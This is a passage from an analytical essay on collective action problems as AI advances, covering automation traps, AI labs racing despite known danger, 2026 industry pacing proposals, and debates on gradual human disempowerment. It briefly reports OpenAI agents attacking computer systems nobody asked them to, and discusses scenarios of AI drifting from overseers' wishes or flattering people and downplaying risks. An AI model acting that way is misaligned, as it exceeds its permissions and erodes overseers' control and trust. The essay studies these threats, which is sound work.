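The firms in the model choose only once, but real firms deal with one another for years and can sometimes sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate. Automation also may not be a dominant strategy in every industry. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) model local service businesses in which a fully staffed firm earns more from each extra customer than an automated one, because people can customise and check the work. Wages paid by other firms bring in those customers, so keeping a full team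 is worth more when other firms keep theirs.

In one of their illustrations, automating would save a firm 37.5% of its payroll. If every other firm keeps its team, a full team brings in extra earnings of about 39% of payroll, so the firm should keep its own. If no other firm does, the extra earnings are about 36%, so the firm should automate. Keeping the team becomes the better choice once about 52% of firms keep theirs. This is an assurance game, in which confidence that the others will keep their teams could be enough for each firm to keep its own.

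This happens only in a narrow range. With Banerjee and Wang's central numbers, both outcomes are stable only if automation would replace between 35.9% and 39.2% of the team. Below that range, firms keep their teams whatever the others do, and above it they automate whatever the others do, as in *The AI Layoff Trap*. The numbers are illustrative, and falling wages would narrow the range further. But they suggest that as AI becomes able to replace more of each team, an industry could move from having no problem, to having one that confidence in other firms could solve, to having one that such confidence could not solve.

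None of this shows that demand has begun to collapse. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 22% of the job cuts they announced in the United States from January to August 2026. But the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves describe a vulnerability, which would become visible if profits fell during mass layoffs.

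### From lost customers to lost influence

The model describes a loss of demand, which a government could reverse by paying displaced workers enough to keep spending. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these payments would not restore the workers' influence, which is what people lose in gradual disempowerment.

Losses of political influence are divided in a similar way. In the example, a firm bears a tenth of the loss in demand it causes. The owners of a company are a tiny fraction of the citizens whose political influence its layoffs weaken, so they bear almost none of that loss. They could understand the loss completely and regret it, and it would still hardly affect their decision.

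The loss of political influence may also be harder to prevent than excessive automation. The ten firms share an interest in restraint because layoffs eventually reduce their own profits. But firms as a group may lose nothing when citizens become weaker, and some would benefit from a workforce that can no longer strike effectively. In that case, an agreement among all the firms would not help the people who are harmed. Even in the model, the 35% automation rate is best only for owners. In the example, a planner who valued a dollar of workers' income only half as much as a dollar of profit would allow no automation.

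A tax would also be harder to design. An official could estimate lost spending from wages, employment records and household budgets, but nobody knows how to put a price on the political influence people lose when a ministry automates its casework.

### Leaving a platform alone or together

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not test their model on real firms, but social media offers evidence that people can be caught in a trap they understand. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, most of whom used TikTok or Instagram.

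They first asked users how much money they would need to give up their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. To encourage honest answers, they said a computer would choose an offer at random and a student could receive it only if it met their price. They then asked what the price would be if all the other participating students at the same university had also been asked to leave in return for payment. Finally, they asked users to choose between a break for all participants, themselves included, and no break. Users who wanted the joint break then said whether they would still choose it over keeping the app and receiving some money. Someone who turned down $20 was in effect paying $20 for everyone to leave.

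These are the average answers, as given in a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026):

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | want $55 | want $47 |
| Leaving when other participants have been asked to leave | want $39 | want $37 |
| All participants leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The first row is the kind of evidence economists normally use to show that a product benefits its users. The last row suggests the opposite. Users wanted to be paid to leave on their own, but on average they would have paid for everyone to leave. Among the Instagram users who wished the app did not exist, 76% said they kept using it mainly for fear of missing out.

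Users disagreed a lot, which the averages do not show. About 60% of TikTok users preferred the joint break to the status quo, but only 46% of Instagram users did, so a ban on Instagram would have gone against the wishes of most of its users in the study. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked about navigation apps such as Google Maps, users on average wanted to be paid even for a joint break, so the students did not simply dislike apps.

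The sample is also selective, since only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Those who refused to join the Instagram study seemed to like the app more, though 39% of them still said they would prefer a world without it. The joint break never happened, because the researchers had said it would go ahead at a university only if they recruited two-thirds of its students, and they did not reach that share at any university. Students had put the chance of an Instagram break at about 45%, so they believed their choices might count when they made them.

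The middle row of the table helps show what kind of trap this is. In a pure assurance game, users would be glad to leave once they expected the others to go. Some TikTok users were, as the share who would leave without payment rose from 8% when everyone else stayed to 28% when the others had been asked to leave. But the average user still wanted $39 to leave, even after the researchers had said they expected 90% of students to comply. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that a way to coordinate may not be enough, because the situation may be closer to a prisoner's dilemma in which users "cannot commit" to staying away. The break they offered involved more than coordination, since they planned to pay the students who needed paying, visit their profiles, and ask for screenshots of their app usage. Anyone who went back early would lose the money.

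## Races between rivals who know the danger

The few companies that build the most advanced AI could slow the drift toward disempowerment, because firms and governments can hand over work only as fast as somebody builds systems that can do it. By the end of November 2026, the leaders of several of these companies had publicly asked for limits on their own industry, but the companies were still racing one another. In a race, learning more about a rival can make a company take more risks, a difficulty that the students deciding whether to leave TikTok did not face.

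### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends on the winner's safety level *s*. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

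A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are equally capable, both know it, and *e* is 1. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. But a team that lowers its safety level to 0.99 wins for certain and gets 0.99. Its rival then does better by dropping to 0.98, and the two keep undercutting each other until neither takes any precautions. Disaster is then certain and both get 0, although both knew at every step how much danger they were adding.

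### What the teams know about one another

Every team in the model understands the danger perfectly. Armstrong and colleagues vary only what the teams know about capability, which for each team is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill mostly decides the race, and a low µ means that a team can easily win by cutting precautions. With *n* teams, the safety levels are as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

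- if no team knows any capability, even its own: µ/(*en*)
- if each team knows only its own capability *x*: *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1))
- if every team knows all the capabilities: Δ/*e* for the leading team, where Δ is its lead over the second

With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1, the first formula gives a safety level of 0.5. A team that cuts its level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so the team gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its risk is now one percentage point higher, which lowers its payoff by 0.005. The two effects cancel out, so neither team wants to change its level.

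When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. A weak team would rarely win, so it has little to lose by making a win more dangerous. Because the most capable team still wins, the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak.

When everyone knows every team's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. If *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to just below 0.2, so its AI would work at most 20% of the time. If it lets the leader win, it gets half of 0.4, also 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. With a smaller lead, the leader would have to take fewer precautions to stay ahead.

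The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bitter rivals, skill matters (*e* = 1, µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two bitter rivals, skill matters more (*e* = 1, µ = 4) | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two milder rivals, skill matters little (*e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five bitter rivals, skill matters (*e* = 1, µ = 2) | 60% | 67% | 67% |

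Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies that release several models a year can't return to that level of ignorance.

The last two columns give the more practical comparison. Between bitter rivals, publishing everyone's capabilities adds danger if skill matters enough, because two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak. In the third row, publication reduces the danger, because a team that does not much mind losing gives up when it sees that it is behind, and the leader can then take more precautions.

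### When it helps to know who is ahead

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a number *m*, called decisiveness, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.5 wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and more than 99% of the time if *m* is 10.

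Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing capabilities makes a race safer than keeping them private, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a tiny lead is enough to win. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut corners to win. The first effect is larger when luck plays a big part in the outcome, and the second is larger when the race is highly decisive. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which a state that is behind also refrains from using a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile.

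Better information might have prevented the race to build the atomic bomb. The United States did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had written to President Roosevelt about the bomb, later said he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail.

It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI companies is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one, because it is clearer which efforts will succeed. That seems to describe AI companies, which build each model on the last. But these companies have no single finish line, and one that is a few weeks behind can keep many of its customers. A company can also cause harm without winning, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter too, since each side then controls less of the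 total risk and has less reason to reduce it.

### Knowing how bad the danger is

News about the danger affects a race differently from news about who is ahead. Suppose two companies value winning at 1, losing to the other at 0.5 and disaster at 0. If both show restraint, there is no danger and each wins half the time. If one proceeds alone, it wins 90% of the time. If the winner is a company that proceeded, disaster follows with probability *d*. The table shows a company's expected payoff, given its own estimate of *d*.

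| | It thinks *d* is 10% | It thinks *d* is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| It proceeds alone | 0.860 | 0.680 |
| Both proceed | 0.675 | 0.525 |
| It restrains alone | 0.505 | 0.415 |

These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is 10% and an assurance game when it is 30%, with the switch at about 22%. Above 67%, a company should hold back even if its rival does not. Convincing evidence that the danger is large can therefore change the game, whereas evidence that the companies are almost level in the race may only make them hurry.

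But both companies have to be convinced. If one believes the danger is 10%, it will proceed whatever its rival does. If the other believes the danger is 30% but knows its rival's view, it will proceed too.

A single report can reveal both a danger and a rival's progress. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the AI safety nonprofit METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The public learned from this that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and competitors learned how quickly Anthropic was moving.

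### What AI developers said and did in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be needed.

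On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He was also worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay proposed three steps. Anthropic would take the first alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The second, common limits on the speed of progress, would need the other companies to cooperate, and the third would need the cooperation of other governments.

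Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Three days earlier, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) had described a similar plea from OpenAI in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

The rivals' first joint commitment was weak. At the White House on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding". It called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but left the companies to police themselves. The same day, OpenAI presented a large set of new products designed to make AI more persistent and independent (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

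On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law with five elements, including risk assessments, audits and a speed limit. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a better one. Anthropic itself would start with a 14-day wait. It had also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

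On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

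### Are the companies trapped?

One explanation is that the companies mean what they say but cannot act on it alone. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 fits this explanation, because Anthropic asks for the longer wait when everyone has to observe it. In his first essay, Amodei also promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the American lead. A company that slowed down alone could not count on avoiding those losses.

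David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, replied bluntly in September that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) summarised in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. That is true, but it does not refute the explanation, which is about what a company loses by slowing down alone. Sacks's point is more useful for raising the question of how large that loss is. Anthropic put off training for six weeks and its rivals did not put it out of business, so a company must be able to survive at least some restraint.

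If the companies were in an assurance game and trusted one another, their nine hours of mutual endorsement should have been enough to start a slowdown. A prisoner's dilemma could explain why none started, but so could other obstacles. The companies endorsed a slower pace without agreeing how slow, so none of them learned what the others would do. Amodei also wrote that some forms of coordination are legally difficult, and competitors who agree to limit output do risk breaking antitrust law. An agreement among American companies also wouldn't bind foreign ones. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

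Amodei also thinks competition can promote safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This "Race to the Top" could make some kinds of restraint profitable. It should work best for practices that a competitor can copy without falling behind, which excludes slowing down. Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example therefore draws others into the race to superintelligence as well as into better safety practices, and considers this a bad trade-off.

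### Do they agree on the danger?

The companies could also disagree much more than their statements suggest. Two executives can both call AI dangerous and sign the same letter even though one sees a 10% chance of disaster and the other sees 30%. In the example above, those two estimates would produce different games.

Amodei believes careful developers can make the risks very small, though not zero. According to VandeHei and Allen, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models altogether. Altman and Brockman wrote their November memo together, but less than two weeks earlier Altman had told the *New York Times* that they differed on the risks and safeguards (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026).

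Outsiders disagree even more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop. Häggström likens the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Häggström also considers a case in which AI goes through six more generations once it can fully improve itself, and the waits would then total only 12 weeks. But 14 days would be a reasonable first experiment for somebody who thought the danger modest and manageable, so the short wait fits this explanation about as well as it fits the trap.

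### Do the statements serve the companies?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that its rules would favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large developers can spread the fixed costs of audits and assessments over a single family of models, but businesses that adapt many small models for their own use cannot. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown imposed on everyone could help to preserve its lead. Talk of enormous danger may also impress investors. Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, although companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus.

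Parts of Amodei's plan fit this explanation poorly. The waiting period would apply to the most advanced models, so it would mainly affect Anthropic and its closest competitors. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. But a company risks little by proposing a strict law that Congress seems unlikely to pass.

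OpenAI kept releasing products while it asked for limits, but a company trapped by competition would do the same, so this does not show that OpenAI took the danger lightly. The *New York Times*, in a report cited by Basu, said that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is harder to blame on competition, and it suggests that those executives either thought the danger was small or cared less about it than they later claimed. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are one side in a dispute, but if they are right, OpenAI's leaders may now hear fewer warnings.

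The three explanations can all be partly true, even of one person. An executive may sincerely fear a race, underestimate the danger by a critic's standards, and notice that the proposed remedy suits the company.

### Evidence that would help to decide

A company's response to a binding offer would be better evidence of whether it is trapped in the race than another essay about the danger. Suppose each company could commit to a 90-day wait, with heavy penalties for breaking it, that took effect only once its main rivals had also signed. A company that wanted to slow down but feared falling behind should accept, while one that thought the danger small would refuse or try to shorten the wait. The leader's acceptance would be weaker evidence, because a freeze protects its lead. The test would be better if the leader had to give up some of that lead, for instance if the company with the most capable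 model had to wait longest.

Each company could publish its estimates of how likely a disaster is at the present pace and at a slower one, and say which test results would change its mind. This would show how far the companies disagree. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders could rely more on that promise if they knew in advance what would convince the company. They could also compare a company's published estimates with those it gives its board, and its public support for a law with what its lobbyists say about particular clauses.

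The simplest test would be for the government to legally permit the companies to agree on a slower pace. If they were in an assurance game and only antitrust law stood in their way, they should reach an agreement quickly. If they still did not slow down, they could no longer blame antitrust law, but they could still say that they had no way to enforce one another's promises or check whether a rival had secretly carried on.

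## Whether people with aligned AI advisers would need to coordinate at all

The executives who asked for a slower pace in 2026 took it for granted that they would have to slow down together. Some critics of the gradual disempowerment argument think that people could stay in charge without any agreement, as long as each had an aligned adviser, meaning an AI that serves that person's interests. Their reasoning has four steps:

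1. People who hold power want to keep it.
2. Aligned advisers will warn them about decisions that would cost them their power.
3. Keeping control costs little, so nobody has to give it up to stay competitive.
4. Self-interest is therefore enough to stop the drift, and nobody needs to negotiate anything.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defended this position in a 2025 online discussion with two researchers who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. "I expect individual powerseeking to suffice for individuals not losing their power," Greenblatt wrote.

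The third step matters most because it challenges the assumption that a firm that keeps people in charge will lose to its rivals. Greenblatt thinks people can safely leave decisions to AI if they still control the proceeds. A shareholder whose company runs entirely on AI still receives dividends and can still vote to change how it works. If that is right, the shareholder gets the benefits of handing over decisions while keeping the control that restraint was meant to protect.

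### Boards that stop checking

The same disagreement had come up four years earlier. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, imagined companies adopting software that manages staff better than people do. Companies that refuse it fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another, and they sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can prove any harm in court. Even their board members can't tell whether the companies still serve human interests. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

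Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks and regulators that try to keep up. It ends the same way each time, because competition pushes every company in the same direction. Critch therefore suspects that changing one company could be harder than changing all of them. Similarly, when a group of friends is walking to a restaurant, persuading everyone to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

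Paul Christiano, who had described his own scenario of a slow catastrophe in 2019, replied that the story made sense only if the AI systems were misaligned. He argued that a company whose AI served the shareholders would automate just as fully and produce just as much, and the shareholders would benefit. He asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the situation to the board if the whole economy was heading for disaster.

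Critch answered that the board might already have given up such meetings because they slowed the company down. The automated chief executive might warn that its decisions would match the board's wishes less closely without the meetings, and the board would tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would want the others to stop, but they would fail to reach a deal, partly because of antitrust law. In this scenario, competition leads the board to go ahead even though the adviser's warning is right and the board understands it.

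Christiano considered such an AI a central example of misalignment, because it drifts away from what its owners want whenever they stop checking. In his view, an aligned AI could act quickly and still return its owners' resources when they asked. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and pointed out that tiny imperfections add up. If each unsupervised decision has a 99.99% chance of matching the board's wishes, and nobody corrects the mistakes, the chance that 10,000 decisions all match is 37%. But an AI trying to serve the board would look for its own mistakes, so they might not accumulate like this.

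They also disagreed about cost. Christiano considered an investor who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%, and estimated that the investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The fall may be smaller than that. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the investor's wealth grows about 6,900-fold and their share falls by 31%. People could apparently afford to spend some of their income on themselves for a very long time before more single-minded investors left them with only a small share of the world's wealth.

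Critch agreed that supporting people would be cheap in the long run, but worried about the early years. One country might develop a business culture in which only efficiency matters, in steps too small to prompt talks between its leaders and a rival's. By the time the rival felt threatened, the first country's leaders would have lost the power to suppress that culture, and the rival would copy it. Christiano asked why people who cared only about power would do better than people who invested just as heavily for the sake of human flourishing. Critch suggested that automated companies with the same simple goal would cooperate unusually well, for example by charging one another less. This is unconvincing, because companies that serve their shareholders could make the same deals whenever both sides gained.

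Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, joined the discussion on Christiano's side. He noted that the United States, its main allies and China produced about two-fifths of the world's output and an even larger share of its AI. If their leaders had honest advisers, he argued, they would learn that an unregulated race was going to kill them, and they were few enough to bargain. He cited their avoidance of nuclear war as support. He conceded that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought they probably would not.

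Another commenter suggested that governments might trust an AI's advice on military strategy because it excelled at everything else, and that the AI might recommend, in good faith, automatic threats that led to war. Shulman replied that an AI capable enough for that role should be able to forecast the danger.

Shulman's argument is more plausible than the claim that nobody needs to coordinate, but it is a different argument, because in it a few governments, helped by their advisers, would still reach an agreement. It also depends on the prospect of imminent death to focus leaders' attention, and leaders who were slowly losing influence might never face that prospect.

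### A race between two teams

David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave Greenblatt a simple model of the problem. Two teams of people and AIs compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by then. The people in team B ask for the same thing, on condition that they stay in charge. Krueger predicted that team A would survive and that its people would no longer be in charge. He argued that an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to hold a meeting can't compete with one whose AI simulates the meeting in seconds.

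Greenblatt replied that if people know how to align AI, team B's condition puts it at almost no disadvantage. Its AI can gather power just as team A's does. It only has to use a tiny fraction of the resources to keep the people alive, and let them decide how the resources are used in the long run. So team B should win almost half the time.

Greenblatt also worked out what happens if alignment is still unsolved. Suppose team B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, and it stops for one month to work on alignment. It then wins only if it was more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If the month's work has a 50% chance of success, team B wins with an aligned AI in one-sixth of cases, down from one-half.

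Greenblatt does not count this as gradual disempowerment, because team B failed to align its AI and team A did not care about control. The distinction is useful for deciding what researchers should work on, but it does not help the people in the two teams, since nobody stays in control in the other five-sixths of cases.

A small extension of the model shows when self-interest would be enough. Suppose both teams want to stay in control and only the winner can. A team that stops for a month has a 50% chance of aligning its AI, and a team that rushes has a lower chance. The table gives the chance that team B's people end up in control.

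| | Rushing gives a 20% chance of alignment | Rushing gives a 40% chance of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams stop for a month | 25% | 25% |
| B rushes while A stops | 13% | 27% |
| Both teams rush | 10% | 20% |
| B stops while A rushes | 17% | 17% |

When rushing gives only a 20% chance, each team does better to stop, whatever the other does. Greenblatt's conclusion then holds, because both teams stop out of self-interest. When rushing gives a 40% chance, each team does better to rush, whatever the other does, and both end up with 20% when they could have had 25%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and even perfectly honest advisers would not resolve it by reporting the odds. When the chance is between 33% and 37.5%, each team does best to copy the other, as in the assurance game.

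Aligned advisers can make an agreement unnecessary when haste is disastrous for whoever hurries. They help less when haste adds a moderate risk but also improves the chance of winning. Greenblatt briefly allowed for this, saying that problems that need coordination might be an exception to the claim that people would act on good advice.

### Paying once or paying repeatedly

Greenblatt thought the main disagreement was about how often people would have to make sacrifices to keep control. If they had to do so only once, a month's delay could be enough. After that, aligned AI systems would help align the next generation of AI and would try to keep people in power.

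Krueger expected people to face the choice again. Even an aligned AI might tell its owner that it could build a successor that would let them win and had a 90% chance of being aligned. Some people would accept. If they accepted the same odds ten times, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 35%. Krueger also expected proof of alignment to remain expensive. Careful owners would have to pay for tests even if their AI was aligned, so owners who skipped the tests could get ahead.

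Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, gives a reason to think the burden of aligning AI would shrink. Millions of AI systems could work on alignment for years, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If they started out fairly well aligned, they should make steady progress, and if they were badly misaligned, the danger would be an AI takeover rather than gradual disempowerment. Davidson therefore doubts that moderately misaligned AI would last long enough to cause a slow loss of control. But Davidson also considers that alignment might become harder as AI becomes more capable and its work more complex, in which case the burden would keep returning.

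Nobody can settle this yet. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November 2026 would apply to each new model used for AI research, so he at least seems to expect several delays.

### What happens to those who fall behind

In Krueger's model, the weaker team disappears. Greenblatt asked why both teams could not survive. If team B ended up slightly less wealthy than team A, its people might think control was well worth the lost wealth.

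Individual companies do disappear when they fall behind. One participant in the discussion compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month, one on a person and five AI workers, the other on ten AI workers. Investors would prefer the second, which could then cut its prices and bankrupt the first. Greenblatt did not deny that nearly everyone might lose their job this way. But people would own the second company too, and feeding everyone on Earth costs only about 1% of world output, so the owners could easily afford to keep everybody else alive.

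A population can lose its position without anyone attacking it. A co-author of the original paper offered an analogy in the comments on Mowshowitz's review, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city, and some of them have human representatives who sincerely defend their interests. The representatives gradually lose influence because they can't do business as freely as the people and organisations in the city that pursue their own growth. Companies keep bidding for the forest and the government keeps taxing it. Eventually, even monkeys with index funds have to sell their land, and then they run out of money paying rent.

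The analogy assumes that somebody in the city has their own money and no loyalty to monkeys. Davidson asks where AI systems would get money of their own. If they earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied AI systems may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. A person could also let an AI invest for them unsupervised and still keep the profits, so competition gives nobody an obvious reason to let the AI keep them.

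Kulveit answered that people who live on investments or taxes depend heavily on the state to protect their property. Davidson pointed out that they already do. But today, as another participant explained, someone who loses their savings can still work. A pensioner who loses their pension may have nothing else, and everyone would be in that position if nobody could earn a wage.

### Which people keep their power

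Even if Greenblatt is right, the argument shows only that some people would keep their power. Greenblatt said the typical person should not find it reassuring. Davidson likewise thinks economic power is likely to become concentrated among a small group if alignment is solved. Davidson considers it about ten times less likely that everyone is disempowered despite solved alignment than that either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI occurs.

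That is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but a weak one to the claim that most people would. A warehouse worker might own no shares and have an employer that no longer needs human labour. An aligned adviser could explain precisely how the worker was losing influence, but the worker could not stop it alone, because one person's strike or vote changes almost nothing. The worker would need to organise with others, and would then face the collective action problem that Olson described in 1965. The worker's AI might also be weaker than the employer's, as Kulveit has argued.

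Good financial advice would not help much if the worker could not act on it. One participant noted in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. Davidson agreed that such restrictions would concentrate wealth among those allowed to invest.

Kulveit doubts that even the most powerful people have as much control as the argument assumes. Prime ministers and chief executives pursue their own interests, but they also serve the institutions they lead, which give them money and status in return. A chief executive who stops pursuing growth may lose their job. On this view, an AI that served a government as an institution would make the decisions and leave officials only to approve them. An AI that served the president personally would turn the republic into a dictatorship, which citizens and other officials would resist. Davidson asks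 why officials would not see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals.

The answer may depend on whether people's formal rights would still give them real power. Greenblatt assumes that shareholders, board members and voters would still have formal rights and could use them once they understood the danger. Kulveit doubts that those rights would continue to bring real power. For example, British kings once had a large say over customs duties and could spend the money. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he now has almost no say over them.

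Another participant objected that British kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later overthrew James II, and subsequent monarchs gave way partly because they could see what might happen if they resisted. This weakens Kulveit's example of a quiet loss, but it doesn't help the argument from self-interest much, because Charles and James knew they had opponents, wanted to keep their power, and lost it anyway. They lost to other people acting together, however, and a truly aligned AI would not join a revolt against its owner.

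### Meeting the problem as it emerges

The slowness of the drift could be an advantage. Davidson argues that people may have no time to respond to a sudden AI takeover or a coup, but they could watch gradual disempowerment develop, learn how it works and use more capable AI to deal with it. If everyone were about to lose control, they would all have a strong reason to act. Davidson therefore sees little need to work on the problem now.

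This argument is strongest for losses that people can reverse. A hospital that relied too heavily on AI could hire human specialists again if it noticed the problem while some were still working. The argument is weaker if people meanwhile lose their means of responding, such as the power to strike. Krueger's point about competition also applies at every stage, because learning more about the problem will not help a company that still can't afford to act.

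Davidson replies that very few people would have to coordinate. If the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of a few AI companies were about to lose everything, they could ask truthful AI systems what was happening and then make a deal. Because they would deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish a partner who broke the agreement. Like Shulman's argument, this describes people coordinating successfully, so it doesn't show that coordination would be unnecessary.

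The co-author who compared people to monkeys was less sure that better advisers would produce better deals. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, that co-author imagined several local governments in an arms race, each with a superhuman diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement, but they might also compete to make irreversible threats, and the government with the weakest diplomat might reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear of being outwitted later. The co-author was unsure whether collective action problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. The two-team model suggests that forecasts alone would not help once rushing is the better choice for each side, so advisers would have to make new kinds of agreement possible.

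People might also stop wanting to prevent the loss. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce much of the culture that shapes what people want, and Kulveit argues that wealth offers limited protection against this. Elon Musk, the richest person in the world, for example, picks up ideas from anonymous accounts whose owners have almost no money. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects some leaders to accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI then does as it likes. Other people would have to match them to stay competitive. A leader might take this bargain even if an honest adviser described it accurately.

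Davidson tried to construct the most convincing version of this scenario. In it, people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. They treat warnings as attacks on their status, and they adopt the belief that AI deserves to inherit the future because that belief justifies what they are already doing. Companies stop selling AI that is truthful about topics that make them look bad, and then believe their own advertising. Davidson found this more persuasive than expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects. Company employees would also have good reasons to want truthful AI for themselves.

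### Whether people would resist

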